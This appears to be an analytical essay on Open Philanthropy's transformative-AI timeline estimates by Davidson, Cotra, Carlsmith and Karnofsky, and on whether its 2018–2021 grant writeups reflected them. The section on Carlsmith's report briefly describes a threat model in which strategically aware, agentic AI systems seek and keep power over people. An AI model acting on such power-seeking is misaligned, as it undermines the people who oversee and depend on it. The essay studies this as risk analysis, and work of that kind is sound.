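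Reviewers suggested less encouraging comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. Davidson did not work out what value of *f* they would imply. His general reply was that AGI is a central aim of a serious scientific field, that most relevant experts think it feasible in principle, and that humans show general intelligence to be possible. This is a good reason not to treat AGI like alchemy, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1/300 and 1/1000. That choice matters because the result is nearly proportional to *f* when *f* is low.

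A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, rejected the approach because a "first trial" of AGI research isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson's report contains a partial answer. He chose *f* by asking how likely success would be within, say, the first hundred years, so it makes no difference whether a trial lasts a year or a month. One can also drop the trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether anyone can sensibly assign such a distribution, and Davidson's only answer to that is his reference classes.

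### The start date

Davidson tried dates other than 1956 for the start of serious effort, because people were interested in thinking machines before then and the computers of 1956 were far less powerful than a brain.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Chance by 2036 if *f* = 1/300 | If *f* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain first became affordable, at about $1 billion | 4.8% | 12% |
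| 1956 | Dartmouth conference | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Moving the start date between 1945 and 2000 makes little difference unless *f* is high, but the earliest start date would make AGI by 2036 very unlikely for any *f*. Davidson argued that a year in ancient Mesopotamia should not count as much as a year of modern research. He weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years. With this weighting and *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3%.

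A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the estimate should be higher for a different reason. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live shortly before it does, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI soon. But this assumes the growth continues until then, which is part of what a forecaster needs to find out.

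### Counting researchers and compute

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort in a fast-growing field. Davidson's first alternative counted each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. If a field grows at a steady rate, every year has the same number of trials, and that number is higher when growth is faster.

He assumed that the calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate each year contains about two and a half times as many trials, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 failures and the next 16 as about 40 new attempts. With the same *f*, the chance by 2036 is roughly 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth also adds past failures, but the new attempts matter more because *f* was so low.

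His second alternative was to count every 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. To do this he had to decide how much compute was equivalent to a given amount of research. In the image recognition study that Cotra also used, the compute requirement halved about five and a half times in seven years, and he thought total research effort had doubled about once in that time. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The chance by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by that year, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

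Davidson also tried methods based on the brain and evolution figures behind Cotra's anchors. These gave between 9% and almost 30%. The highest figures came from methods that count failures only from the point when a training run has used as much compute as a brain does in two weeks. AI had passed that point only recently, so there were very few failures to count. He weighted the four compute-based methods equally and got a central estimate of 15%, though he admitted that the biological comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of the report.

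### Davidson's estimates for 2036 and 2100

Davidson combined the three ways of counting and gave some probability to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of each way of counting according to how strongly it had implied that AGI would exist by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, *f* | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start around 2000 or later | None | 15% | 80% |
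| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He set the weights by intuition and gave readers an online tool for trying their own. Counting only calendar years would have given about 4%, so roughly half of the central estimate for 2036 comes from growth in researchers and compute.

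The estimates for 2100 depend on what happens to that growth later. In the central case, Davidson assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and stay there for the rest of the century. Using Cotra's much higher spending forecast would raise Davidson's 20% estimate, even without her biological anchors.

#### Steps on the way to AGI

Under Davidson's rule, the yearly chance of building AGI is highest in the first year, yet nobody could have built it in 1957. He responded to this problem with a version in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own chance of success. This lowers the probability in the early years and raises it later. If the chance of AGI within the first century stays at 25%, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% when two achievements are required, and to about 7% when many are.

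That reply works only because the calculation includes no information about how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2. Davidson deliberately left out such information because using it would require judging how close AI was to AGI.

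He expected readers to add evidence of this kind themselves. Existing systems were clearly not close to AGI, so his figures for the next few years were too high. A reader who ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He also told readers to move towards the higher probabilities in expert surveys and Cotra's report, to the extent that they trusted those sources.

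### Carlsmith's 65% by 2070

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns the danger that AI systems will take power from humans. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them together. The first premise is the timeline: by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build what he called APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

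- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model represents reasonably accurately what it would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

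A system with all three properties could understand that power would help it achieve its objectives, and could be good enough at the relevant tasks to gain that power. It would not have to do every job, or even most jobs, as well as a human. The 65% is the probability that people *could* build such systems at an affordable price. The second premise, that they would have strong incentives to do so, had its own probability.

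Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise was his personal judgement, not the output of a forecasting model. He wrote that his view came partly from Open Philanthropy's own investigations, including those of Cotra and Davidson, and he also cited a public forecasting website and a survey of AI researchers. He could imagine a somewhat lower figure but thought anything under 10% would be strangely confident.

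Because he multiplied the probabilities of his premises, halving the 65% and changing nothing else would also halve the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2070. But APS systems that arrived in 2080 would be just as dangerous, so a later date would mostly postpone the risk.

### Could the economy grow that fast?

One possible objection is that the world economy has never grown by anything like the 30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson acknowledged that 150 years of steady American growth per person might be a reason to lower his estimates.

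Over a longer period, growth has tended to speed up as the economy became larger. David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and found this pattern for most of that time. When he projected it forward, output became infinite, with a median date of 2047. He didn't believe that output could be infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run and may not settle into the steady growth of the last century.

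Davidson examined the economics in a second report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, in June 2021. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that could replace human workers might restore it, because an economy could spend its extra output on more of these systems, including ones that do research. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson found it plausible that growth would be ten times faster by 2100 if AI could replace people in most jobs. The report links to reviews by economists, some of them sceptical.

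Roodman's and Davidson's work weakens the objection that growth of this kind is too strange to take seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI might cause such growth. Roodman's data contain no information about AI, and an acceleration that stopped several decades ago may not resume.

### Which estimates agree

| Estimate | Event | By 2036 | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI exists | At least 10%, counted from 2016 | – |
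| Cotra, 2020 | Somebody can afford the compute to train transformative AI | About 20%, by interpolation | 78% by 2100 |
| Davidson, March 2021 | AGI exists | 8% | 20% by 2100 |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | APS systems are possible and affordable | – | 65% by 2070 |

Davidson's 8% is compatible with Karnofsky's 2016 minimum of 10% over twenty years, which at a constant yearly chance is equivalent to 8.1% over the last sixteen. The figures are this close by coincidence, since Karnofsky gave a minimum for a broader event and Davidson gave a central estimate for AGI. Because AGI is the narrower event, Davidson's estimate still gives Karnofsky's minimum some support from a different kind of evidence. That support is weaker for a reader who accepts only the calendar-year figure of 4%.

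Carlsmith's 65% is close to what Cotra's model implies for 2070, but he had read her report and relied on it, so his estimate is hardly independent confirmation of hers. Cotra was also forecasting transformative AI, while Carlsmith was forecasting APS systems. Cheap AI tools that made no plans of their own could together transform the economy without being an APS system, and an APS system would not transform the economy if nobody chose to deploy it.

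The largest gap is between Cotra's 78% and Davidson's 20% for 2100. Part of it exists because Cotra estimated when the compute to train transformative AI would be affordable, while Davidson estimated when AGI would be developed. Transformative AI could arrive without AGI, and the compute may be affordable before anyone knows how to use it. More of the gap probably comes from the evidence they used, since Davidson mostly left out estimates of the compute required and assumed much lower spending. His 20% was a starting point for people who had yet to consider evidence like hers, so they could have agreed about the date of AGI and still published these numbers.

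## 2021: the Most Important Century estimates

In the summer of 2021 Karnofsky turned his staff's reports into estimates of his own. He published them on Cold Takes in a series called "Most Important Century", in which he argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. He brought the evidence together on 7 September in *AI Timelines*, where he gave transformative AI:

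- more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036
- about a 50% chance by 2060
- about a two-thirds chance by 2100

Cold Takes was Holden Karnofsky's personal blog. On its *About* page, in July 2021, he introduced himself as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and added that "all opinions are my own". Klein did not keep the two roles apart in *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, a New York Times transcript from that October. He reasoned that Karnofsky and his team had to be serious about strange questions because they were actually giving away money.

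### PASTA

In the series, Karnofsky described transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". That definition is too vague to judge whether a forecast came true, so he focused on one kind of AI that he thought could have this effect. He called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology, either as one system or as several together.

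In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky sketched how existing methods might produce PASTA. People could train an AI to play a "game" of advancing science, with moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, while human judges scored its progress. He called this wildly impractical and thought it more likely that people would train separate systems to write papers, check them for errors or manage other systems. Each would have its own source of revenue, and eventually they could together do all the research work that used to require a person. Cotra had based her cost estimate on a single enormous model, but Karnofsky did not expect anyone to build PASTA that way.

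PASTA resembles the science condition in the 2016 definition, but that condition required AI to develop only one revolutionary technology, whereas PASTA must be able to advance science and technology in general. The 2016 definition also covered cheap machine labour and AI-centred weapons, neither of which requires automated science.

Cotra's 2020 definition of transformative AI is based on a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she explained that she chose this figure because growth had risen from about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to about 1% after it. Karnofsky thought PASTA might push growth to 100% a year or more, which would easily satisfy her definition. But AI that replaced most workers and left research to people might also satisfy it without being PASTA.

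PASTA is therefore narrower than either earlier concept, so a forecaster should give it a somewhat lower probability. Karnofsky blurred the difference by forecasting "something PASTA-like enough to qualify" as transformative AI. He also put forecasts of several kinds of AI in one table, noting that all of them concerned AI at least as capable as PASTA.

### How he combined the sources

Three of his sources gave probabilities for particular years: a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's compute model and Davidson's priors.

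| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2017 | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's compute model, as Karnofsky summarised it | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson's priors, for AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky, 2021** | **More than 10%** | **About 50%** | **About two-thirds** |

He published no formula or weights. An equal average of the three sources would give about 57% by 2100, and an average of only the survey and the compute model would give 75%. His figure lies between these percentages, which fits his description of Davidson's priors as a starting point to update from.

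#### The survey

Katja Grace and colleagues published the survey in 2017. Its 352 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers match Karnofsky's estimates almost exactly, but he put little weight on them because they changed so much with the wording of the questions.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky cited Cotra's comparison of the survey's answers. The median date for machines that could do every task was about 2061. A randomly chosen group of respondents was asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was about 2138. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should soon be able to do every job. The median date for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of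 the tasks. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents weren't thinking very hard about the questions. He had made a similar complaint in 2016, that people answered such surveys off the cuff. By 2021 the survey was also four years old and predated GPT-3.

#### Why he relied on the compute model

Karnofsky rejected another possible method, charting how impressive AI systems had become and extending the line, because nobody could agree on what to measure. Machines had beaten the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs. He had also often heard one researcher call a result huge while another dismissed it as minor.

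Karnofsky wanted to extrapolate a measurable underlying quantity, even if its effects were not yet visible. For example, hospitals were not overflowing with COVID-19 patients in January 2020, but the growth in case counts already suggested that they might. For transformative AI, Cotra's model used the amount of compute that people could afford.

Karnofsky considered her report the most informative forecast available, because people could examine and dispute each assumption separately and check many of them against later developments. He trusted it less than a climate model, which rests on decades of work by many experts. He also thought its forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, since researchers might well find a cheaper method than brute-force training. But he preferred to err on the conservative side, and his best guesses were similar to hers.

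Karnofsky gave his most explicit account of how he reached his numbers in a November 2021 post on Cold Takes, after the series had ended. By 2060, he wrote, AI developers would be "swimming in compute" and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects, he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a significant burden of proof.

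This adjustment is enough to explain most of the gap between his median and Cotra's. A straight line from 10% by 2036 to 60–65% by 2060 reaches 50% around 2054, so his median of 2060 is roughly her forecast moved later because the conclusion sounded strange.

In the same post, he gave the range of opinion that he could understand for each date.

| Year | His estimate | Range he could understand |
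|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The range for 2036 lies almost entirely above his estimate. Every argument he had heard for arrival by 2036 depended on several uncertain things going right. Training might have to involve long tasks, which would make it too expensive, or 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data. But a boom in investment could also sustain itself, as profitable applications paid for better AI.

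### The burden of proof

Karnofsky wrote a Cold Takes post about the reaction that his claims were "too wild". He thought people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look unlikely. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a skeptic can point to the huge number of startups that never became Google. The comparison gives a starting probability, and the founder needs evidence strong enough to overcome it.

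Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds. He gave at least a 50% chance that, soon afterwards, humans as we know them would no longer be the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 17% for the whole sequence this century. His biggest past hesitation was about the title of the series. There have been at least 500 human centuries, and there may be many more to come, so the chance that any given one is the most important might be 1 in 1,000 or far less.

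Karnofsky replied that if a galaxy-wide civilisation is coming at all, it will plausibly begin within the next 100,000 years. That gives each of the next thousand centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it begins, which he admitted was still about a hundred times too low. To close the gap, he pointed to ways this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century. He did not estimate how much each of these should raise the probability, leaving readers to judge whether together they raise it a hundredfold.

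Davidson's priors give a starting probability for the AI forecast itself. Karnofsky thought they were not much lower than his own figures and left no enormous burden of proof. For 2036, Davidson's 8% is close to Karnofsky's 10%, but for 2060 the figures are 13% and 50%. To get from Davidson's figures to Karnofsky's, evidence about AI would have to raise the odds about sevenfold for 2060 and eightfold for 2100. That isn't an extraordinary increase, but a reader who distrusts both the survey and the compute model has little reason to accept it.

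Karnofsky also considered the steady growth of rich economies over the past two centuries. If AI were about to change everything, one might expect growth to be speeding up already. He called this a reasonable perspective and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, which may help explain why he gave only a minimum probability for 2036, while the survey implied 20%. The argument worried him less for later dates, because Roodman's model of long-run growth, projected forward, implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He treated this projection as a reason to lower the burden of proof, not as a forecast.

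### Forecasting without a field of experts

Karnofsky acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported even the claim of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, though he did not think any consensus opposed it either. Forecasting transformative AI involves machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no profession covers them all. He objected to leaving the question to AI researchers, comparing this to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

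Karnofsky imagined a reader who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and who wanted to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts agreed, as they do on climate change. He accepted this description of the discussion but gave three reasons not to wait.

The first was time. He feared something like a slow COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis showed a problem coming but institutions did not know how to respond to something so unfamiliar.

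Karnofsky also thought that taking the hypothesis seriously was the best way to find out if it was wrong. When he and his colleagues first took the arguments to AI researchers and economists, they could not state the arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute. They wrote the technical reports partly to fix this, and then commissioned outside reviews. Afterwards, Karnofsky believed the hypothesis more strongly. He hoped that making it well known would draw out better critics, if any existed.

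Finally, he argued that anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem. He would accept some risk of self-delusion to avoid that.

These are three good reasons to study the question and make some preparations. They support the specific numbers much less, because they would apply equally well if the chance by 2060 were 20%.

#### Reliance on his own staff

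Every source in Karnofsky's table that gave a probability or a date for AI or explosive growth was an Open Philanthropy report, except the survey, to which he gave little weight. He disclosed this and said where readers could find the reviews. Machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, economists had reviewed Davidson's work on growth, and specialists in probability and related subjects had reviewed Davidson's priors. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but Karnofsky thought none showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's projection or Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts.

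*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which an outside group later wrote as a training exercise, concluded that the probabilities in his post were reasonable given the reports, and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports. This is useful evidence that he summarised his sources fairly, but it does not show that the sources were right.

Davidson's 20% by 2100 is far below Karnofsky's two-thirds, so the reports did not simply repeat what the head of the organisation already believed. A more serious concern is that the same few people influenced most of this work. In the acknowledgements to *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky traced a huge amount of his thinking to Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. Amodei and Christiano had also influenced Cotra's project, and Amodei had influenced the 2016 estimate. The agreement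 between the 2016, 2020 and 2021 estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would be.

### How the numbers changed after 2016

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate did not cover dates after 2036. One way to compare it with the later estimates is to assume a constant yearly chance of transformative AI that adds up to exactly 10% over twenty years, and to start from 2021, given that it had not yet been developed.

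| Chance of arrival | 2016 minimum, constant yearly chance | Cotra, 2020 | Karnofsky, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 7.6% | 15% to 20%, by interpolation | More than 10% |
| By 2060 | 19% | More than 50% | About 50% |
| By 2100 | 34% | 78% | About two-thirds |

The 2021 figure for 2036 might be a small increase, from 7.6% to something over 10%. It might equally be no change, because "at least 10%" in 2016 allowed for a higher figure. Karnofsky did not say which. In November 2021 he returned to the 2016 wording, "at least 10%", although a quarter of the original twenty years had passed.

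The estimates for 2060 and 2100 were the main addition to the 2016 forecast. In 2016, Karnofsky had thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. By 2021, he thought it would more likely than not arrive this century, though he still gave a one-in-three chance that it would arrive after 2100 or never.

If his figure for 2036 is exactly 10%, his estimates imply a yearly chance of about 0.7% until then, 2.4% from 2036 to 2060 and 1% for the rest of the century. This rise and fall fits the view that compute is the main obstacle. On that view, the chance is highest in the decades when enough compute first becomes affordable, and it falls after 2060 because if transformative AI hasn't been developed by then, something else is probably missing.

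On that curve, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 36%, compared with Cotra's 50%. The ten-year difference between their medians is small compared with the uncertainty each expressed. Cotra thought anything from 2040 to 2080 was a plausible median, and Karnofsky could understand someone who gave only 25% by 2060.

### What he thought people should do

On 14 September, in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky explained why he could not offer much of a programme of action.

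Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about the problem. People who emphasise caution worry most that someone will build PASTA too hastily and lose control of it, or that rival countries will rush to use it against each other. They tend to favour slower development and cooperation between governments. People who emphasise competition worry about who builds it first, and may want to speed up a country or laboratory they trust. Each group can therefore think the other is doing harm. Karnofsky took both views seriously but feared that the competition view would attract too much support, partly because competing is exciting and lucrative.

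Which view is right depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the danger ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Despite his own estimates, he also listed as an open question whether to expect transformative AI within 10 to 20 years or much later.

He did recommend some work that he thought would help in either case:

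- technical research on keeping AI systems under human control
- research into strategic questions, including the ones he could not answer
- efforts to give governments better values and more thoughtful decision-makers
- building communities of people who take the risks seriously, especially people who might work in AI laboratories or government

He was much less confident about money. He wrote that there was "no easy translation" between donations and better odds, and that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not solve the problem. In the last post, *Call to Vigilance*, he asked readers to take the few clearly helpful actions available and prepare to do more later, for example by learning about AI or changing careers, rather than rush to do something and then move on. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills, because he and his colleagues often had trouble finding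 suitable people for jobs at the organisations they funded.

#### Can a funder use such a broad forecast?

Karnofsky said he mainly wanted to decide how seriously to take the possibility of the most important century, and that rough bounds were enough for that. This is reasonable, but a forecast spread from 2036 to beyond 2100 may give little guidance to a funder who already takes the possibility seriously and has to choose between projects.

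His estimates, about 10% for arrival by 2036 and about 40% for the following 24 years, help somewhat with that choice. Suppose one project is useful only if transformative AI arrives in the first period and another only if it arrives in the second. To be equally worthwhile, the first project has to do four times as much good as the second when it succeeds. If a funder instead put 30% on arrival by 2036 and kept 50% for arrival by 2060, the first would have to do only two-thirds as much good as the second. Karnofsky could understand both views of 2036, so the choice depends heavily on a probability for which he had given only a lower bound.

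How much more a project achieves if AI arrives early is a separate question. In a later forum discussion, *Broad Timelines*, one contributor argued that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage because fewer people are doing it now and a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. Open Philanthropy had used a similar argument for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, but Karnofsky did not apply it to his new probabilities in the posts on forecasting and action.

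#### The connection with grants

Karnofsky connected the research with grantmaking in general. He wrote in September that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports to inform its grants for the long-run future. In an August 2021 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he wrote the series partly because "we're making really big decisions based on this strong belief". The website of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, carried a description of the interview that called his views part of the worldview driving the strategy and grants of the team working on the long-run future.

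These statements are good evidence that belief in a momentous century influenced funding, but weaker evidence that the estimated dates did, because someone with a median of 2040 and someone with a median of 2080 could both hold that belief. In the posts on forecasting and action, Karnofsky did not tie any of the three probabilities to a particular grant or budget, or explain how spending would change if his median moved by twenty years.

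## What grant writeups of 2018 to 2021 said about time

In 21 writeups of AI grants from 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy staff never gave a probability or a year for the arrival of transformative AI. They referred vaguely to time in five of the writeups and didn't mention it in the other sixteen. The 21 grants total about $136 million, three quarters of which went to one think tank. Open Philanthropy made many other AI grants in these years, and staff may have written about those differently.

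Cotra's draft of September 2020 had no visible effect on the writeups. At least seven of the 21 grants, worth about $60 million, came after it, and the only phrase about time in their writeups is one that staff had used since 2018. The table ends with two documents that each cover many grants, a post on AI governance and a request for research proposals, because they have slightly more on timing.

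| Date | Grantee | Amount | Words about time | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,245,000 | "may eventually lead to" | Vague |
| 2018 | Two AI scholarships | $159,000 | – | Nothing |
| June 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | – | Nothing |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55,000,000 | "in the coming years"; "over the long run" | Vague; link to the blog's case for AI |
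| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | – | Nothing; refers to earlier writeups |
| May 2019 | AI Fellowship, 2019 class | $2,325,000 | "may eventually lead to" | Vague |
| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | – | Nothing |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | – | Nothing |
| November 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with CHAI | $705,000 | – | Nothing |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1,593,333 | – | Nothing; refers to earlier writeups |
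| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | – | Nothing; refers to earlier writeups |
| 2020 | AI Fellowship, 2020 class | $2,300,000 | "may eventually lead to" | Vague |
| 2020 | MIT, for Neil Thompson | $550,688 | – | Nothing |
| 2020 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $450,000 | – | Nothing; refers to earlier writeups |
| November 2020 | AI Impacts | $50,000 | – | Nothing |
| November 2020 | Future of Life Institute | $176,000 | – | Nothing |
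| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | – | Nothing |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | – | Nothing |
| April 2021 | AI Fellowship, 2021 class | $1,000,000 | "may eventually lead to" | Vague |
| July 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for a competition | $70,000 | – | Nothing |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | – | Nothing |
| December 2020 | *Post on AI governance grants* | – | "in the coming decades" | Vague; links to the 2016 posts |
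| October 2021 | *Request for alignment proposals* | Up to $1,000,000 each | "later this century" | Vague; a draft cites the estimates |

The four vague phrases about the AI Fellowship, which funded PhD students in machine learning, all come from one reused sentence. Staff wrote for the 2018 class that progress in AI "may eventually lead to" changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolutions. They repeated the sentence in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and for the 2020 and 2021 classes, the last of which came seven months after Cotra's draft. "Eventually" is compatible with every estimate the staff had published. People reuse standard paragraphs without rethinking them, so the repetition is poor evidence that anyone's views had stayed the same.

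Most of the other writeups are too short to contain an argument. Open Philanthropy wrote that the 2021 CHAI renewal, nearly $12 million over five years, would let the centre expand its research and student training. Staff wrote that the 2018 scholarships were meant to help the field grow. They did not use a timeline even when the research concerned timelines. According to Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)*, which reproduces the grant text, Thompson's group planned to study algorithmic improvement, the compute that machine learning methods use, and the cost of deep learning projects. Cotra needed much the same information for her model.

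### The largest grant

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues at length for a $55 million grant over five years to set up CSET, a think tank that would advise the American government on technology and security. Its head was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

Staff expected more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept progressing quickly "in the coming years". They thought such action could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that nobody could yet foresee, so policymakers would need good advice. They also thought that people in national security often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race.

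These reasons do not depend on transformative AI arriving by any particular date. Someone who expected it in 2100 could still think that governments would soon be making decisions about AI, and that advisers who understood the subject would improve those decisions. Staff explained the size of the grant partly by the long commitment a new centre needs, whereas for the 2017 OpenAI grant they had cited the chance that transformative AI would arrive early.

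Open Philanthropy worried that the CSET grant might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. It also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early. The writeup gave no date for transformative AI, though one would have helped in weighing these worries, since their seriousness depends on how much time is left. A centre that needs five years to establish itself is hardly too early if there is a fair chance of transformative AI within fifteen years, but a funder could wait if the technology is sixty years away. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had written the 2016 review of AI timelines, so the omission is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the estimates.

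In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $47 million in two grants, bringing the total to about $102 million. The January writeup and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* both say the purpose was to "augment" the original support, particularly for work on security and AI.

### Why staff published fewer reasons

Open Philanthropy decided well before 2018 to write less about its grants. In September 2016, four months after publishing his timeline estimate, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though they would still do so for many, especially representative or interesting ones. A note in Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* says that staff had generally published an in-depth writeup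 of most grants, but that this would "no longer be the default".

Karnofsky used AI as an example of how much work it took to explain the organisation's reasoning publicly. His two posts on AI that year had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people, and still gave only a broad outline. The organisation increasingly relied on experts, including its technical advisors on AI, and he saw a "rapidly growing gap" between its reasons and those it could share efficiently. Explaining had also become less useful, because staff could not make their full case to a general audience and so got few helpful criticisms from it.

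Karnofsky also thought publishing more could do harm, because some people might see Open Philanthropy's work on AI as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as overconfident and obsessed with technology. A published date for transformative AI could provoke either reaction. That may have made staff reluctant to include one, but Karnofsky did not mention dates when he raised this concern, and he had published his own.

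Programme officers used to write a single document, both to recommend a grant internally and to explain it publicly. By September 2016 other staff were writing a separate public version, the change that matters most for interpreting the pages. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the later procedure, in which the communications team drafts the text. The people who approved a grant had therefore read a different document from the one on the website.

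Short explanations were also common outside AI. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, Grilo (February 2024) looked at the largest grant in each of the organisation's 30 focus areas and found that 23 of the 30 writeups had a main text of one paragraph. The average grant in this group was $14.2 million. The brevity of the AI pages is therefore not evidence that staff were hiding their views on AI in particular.

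#### Grants set by a committee

A committee decided the amounts for four of the 21 grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a set budget. Members could also vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final amounts.

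Staff presented the committee as an experiment for some of their largest grantees in the effective altruism community. They had found it hard to judge the right size for each grant, and harder still to understand the organisations well enough to oversee them. They also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply staff had investigated, and wanted to correct that. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022.

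An average of several votes can be hard to explain even when each vote has a clear reason. Suppose three members are dividing $10 million. One expects transformative AI within fifteen years, thinks MIRI's theoretical work will come too late, and gives MIRI $1 million. Another expects it in sixty years and gives $6 million. The third has no view about dates but admires the researchers and gives $5 million. MIRI receives the average, $4 million. Timelines strongly affected two of the votes, but no single rationale for the $4 million would be true of all three members.

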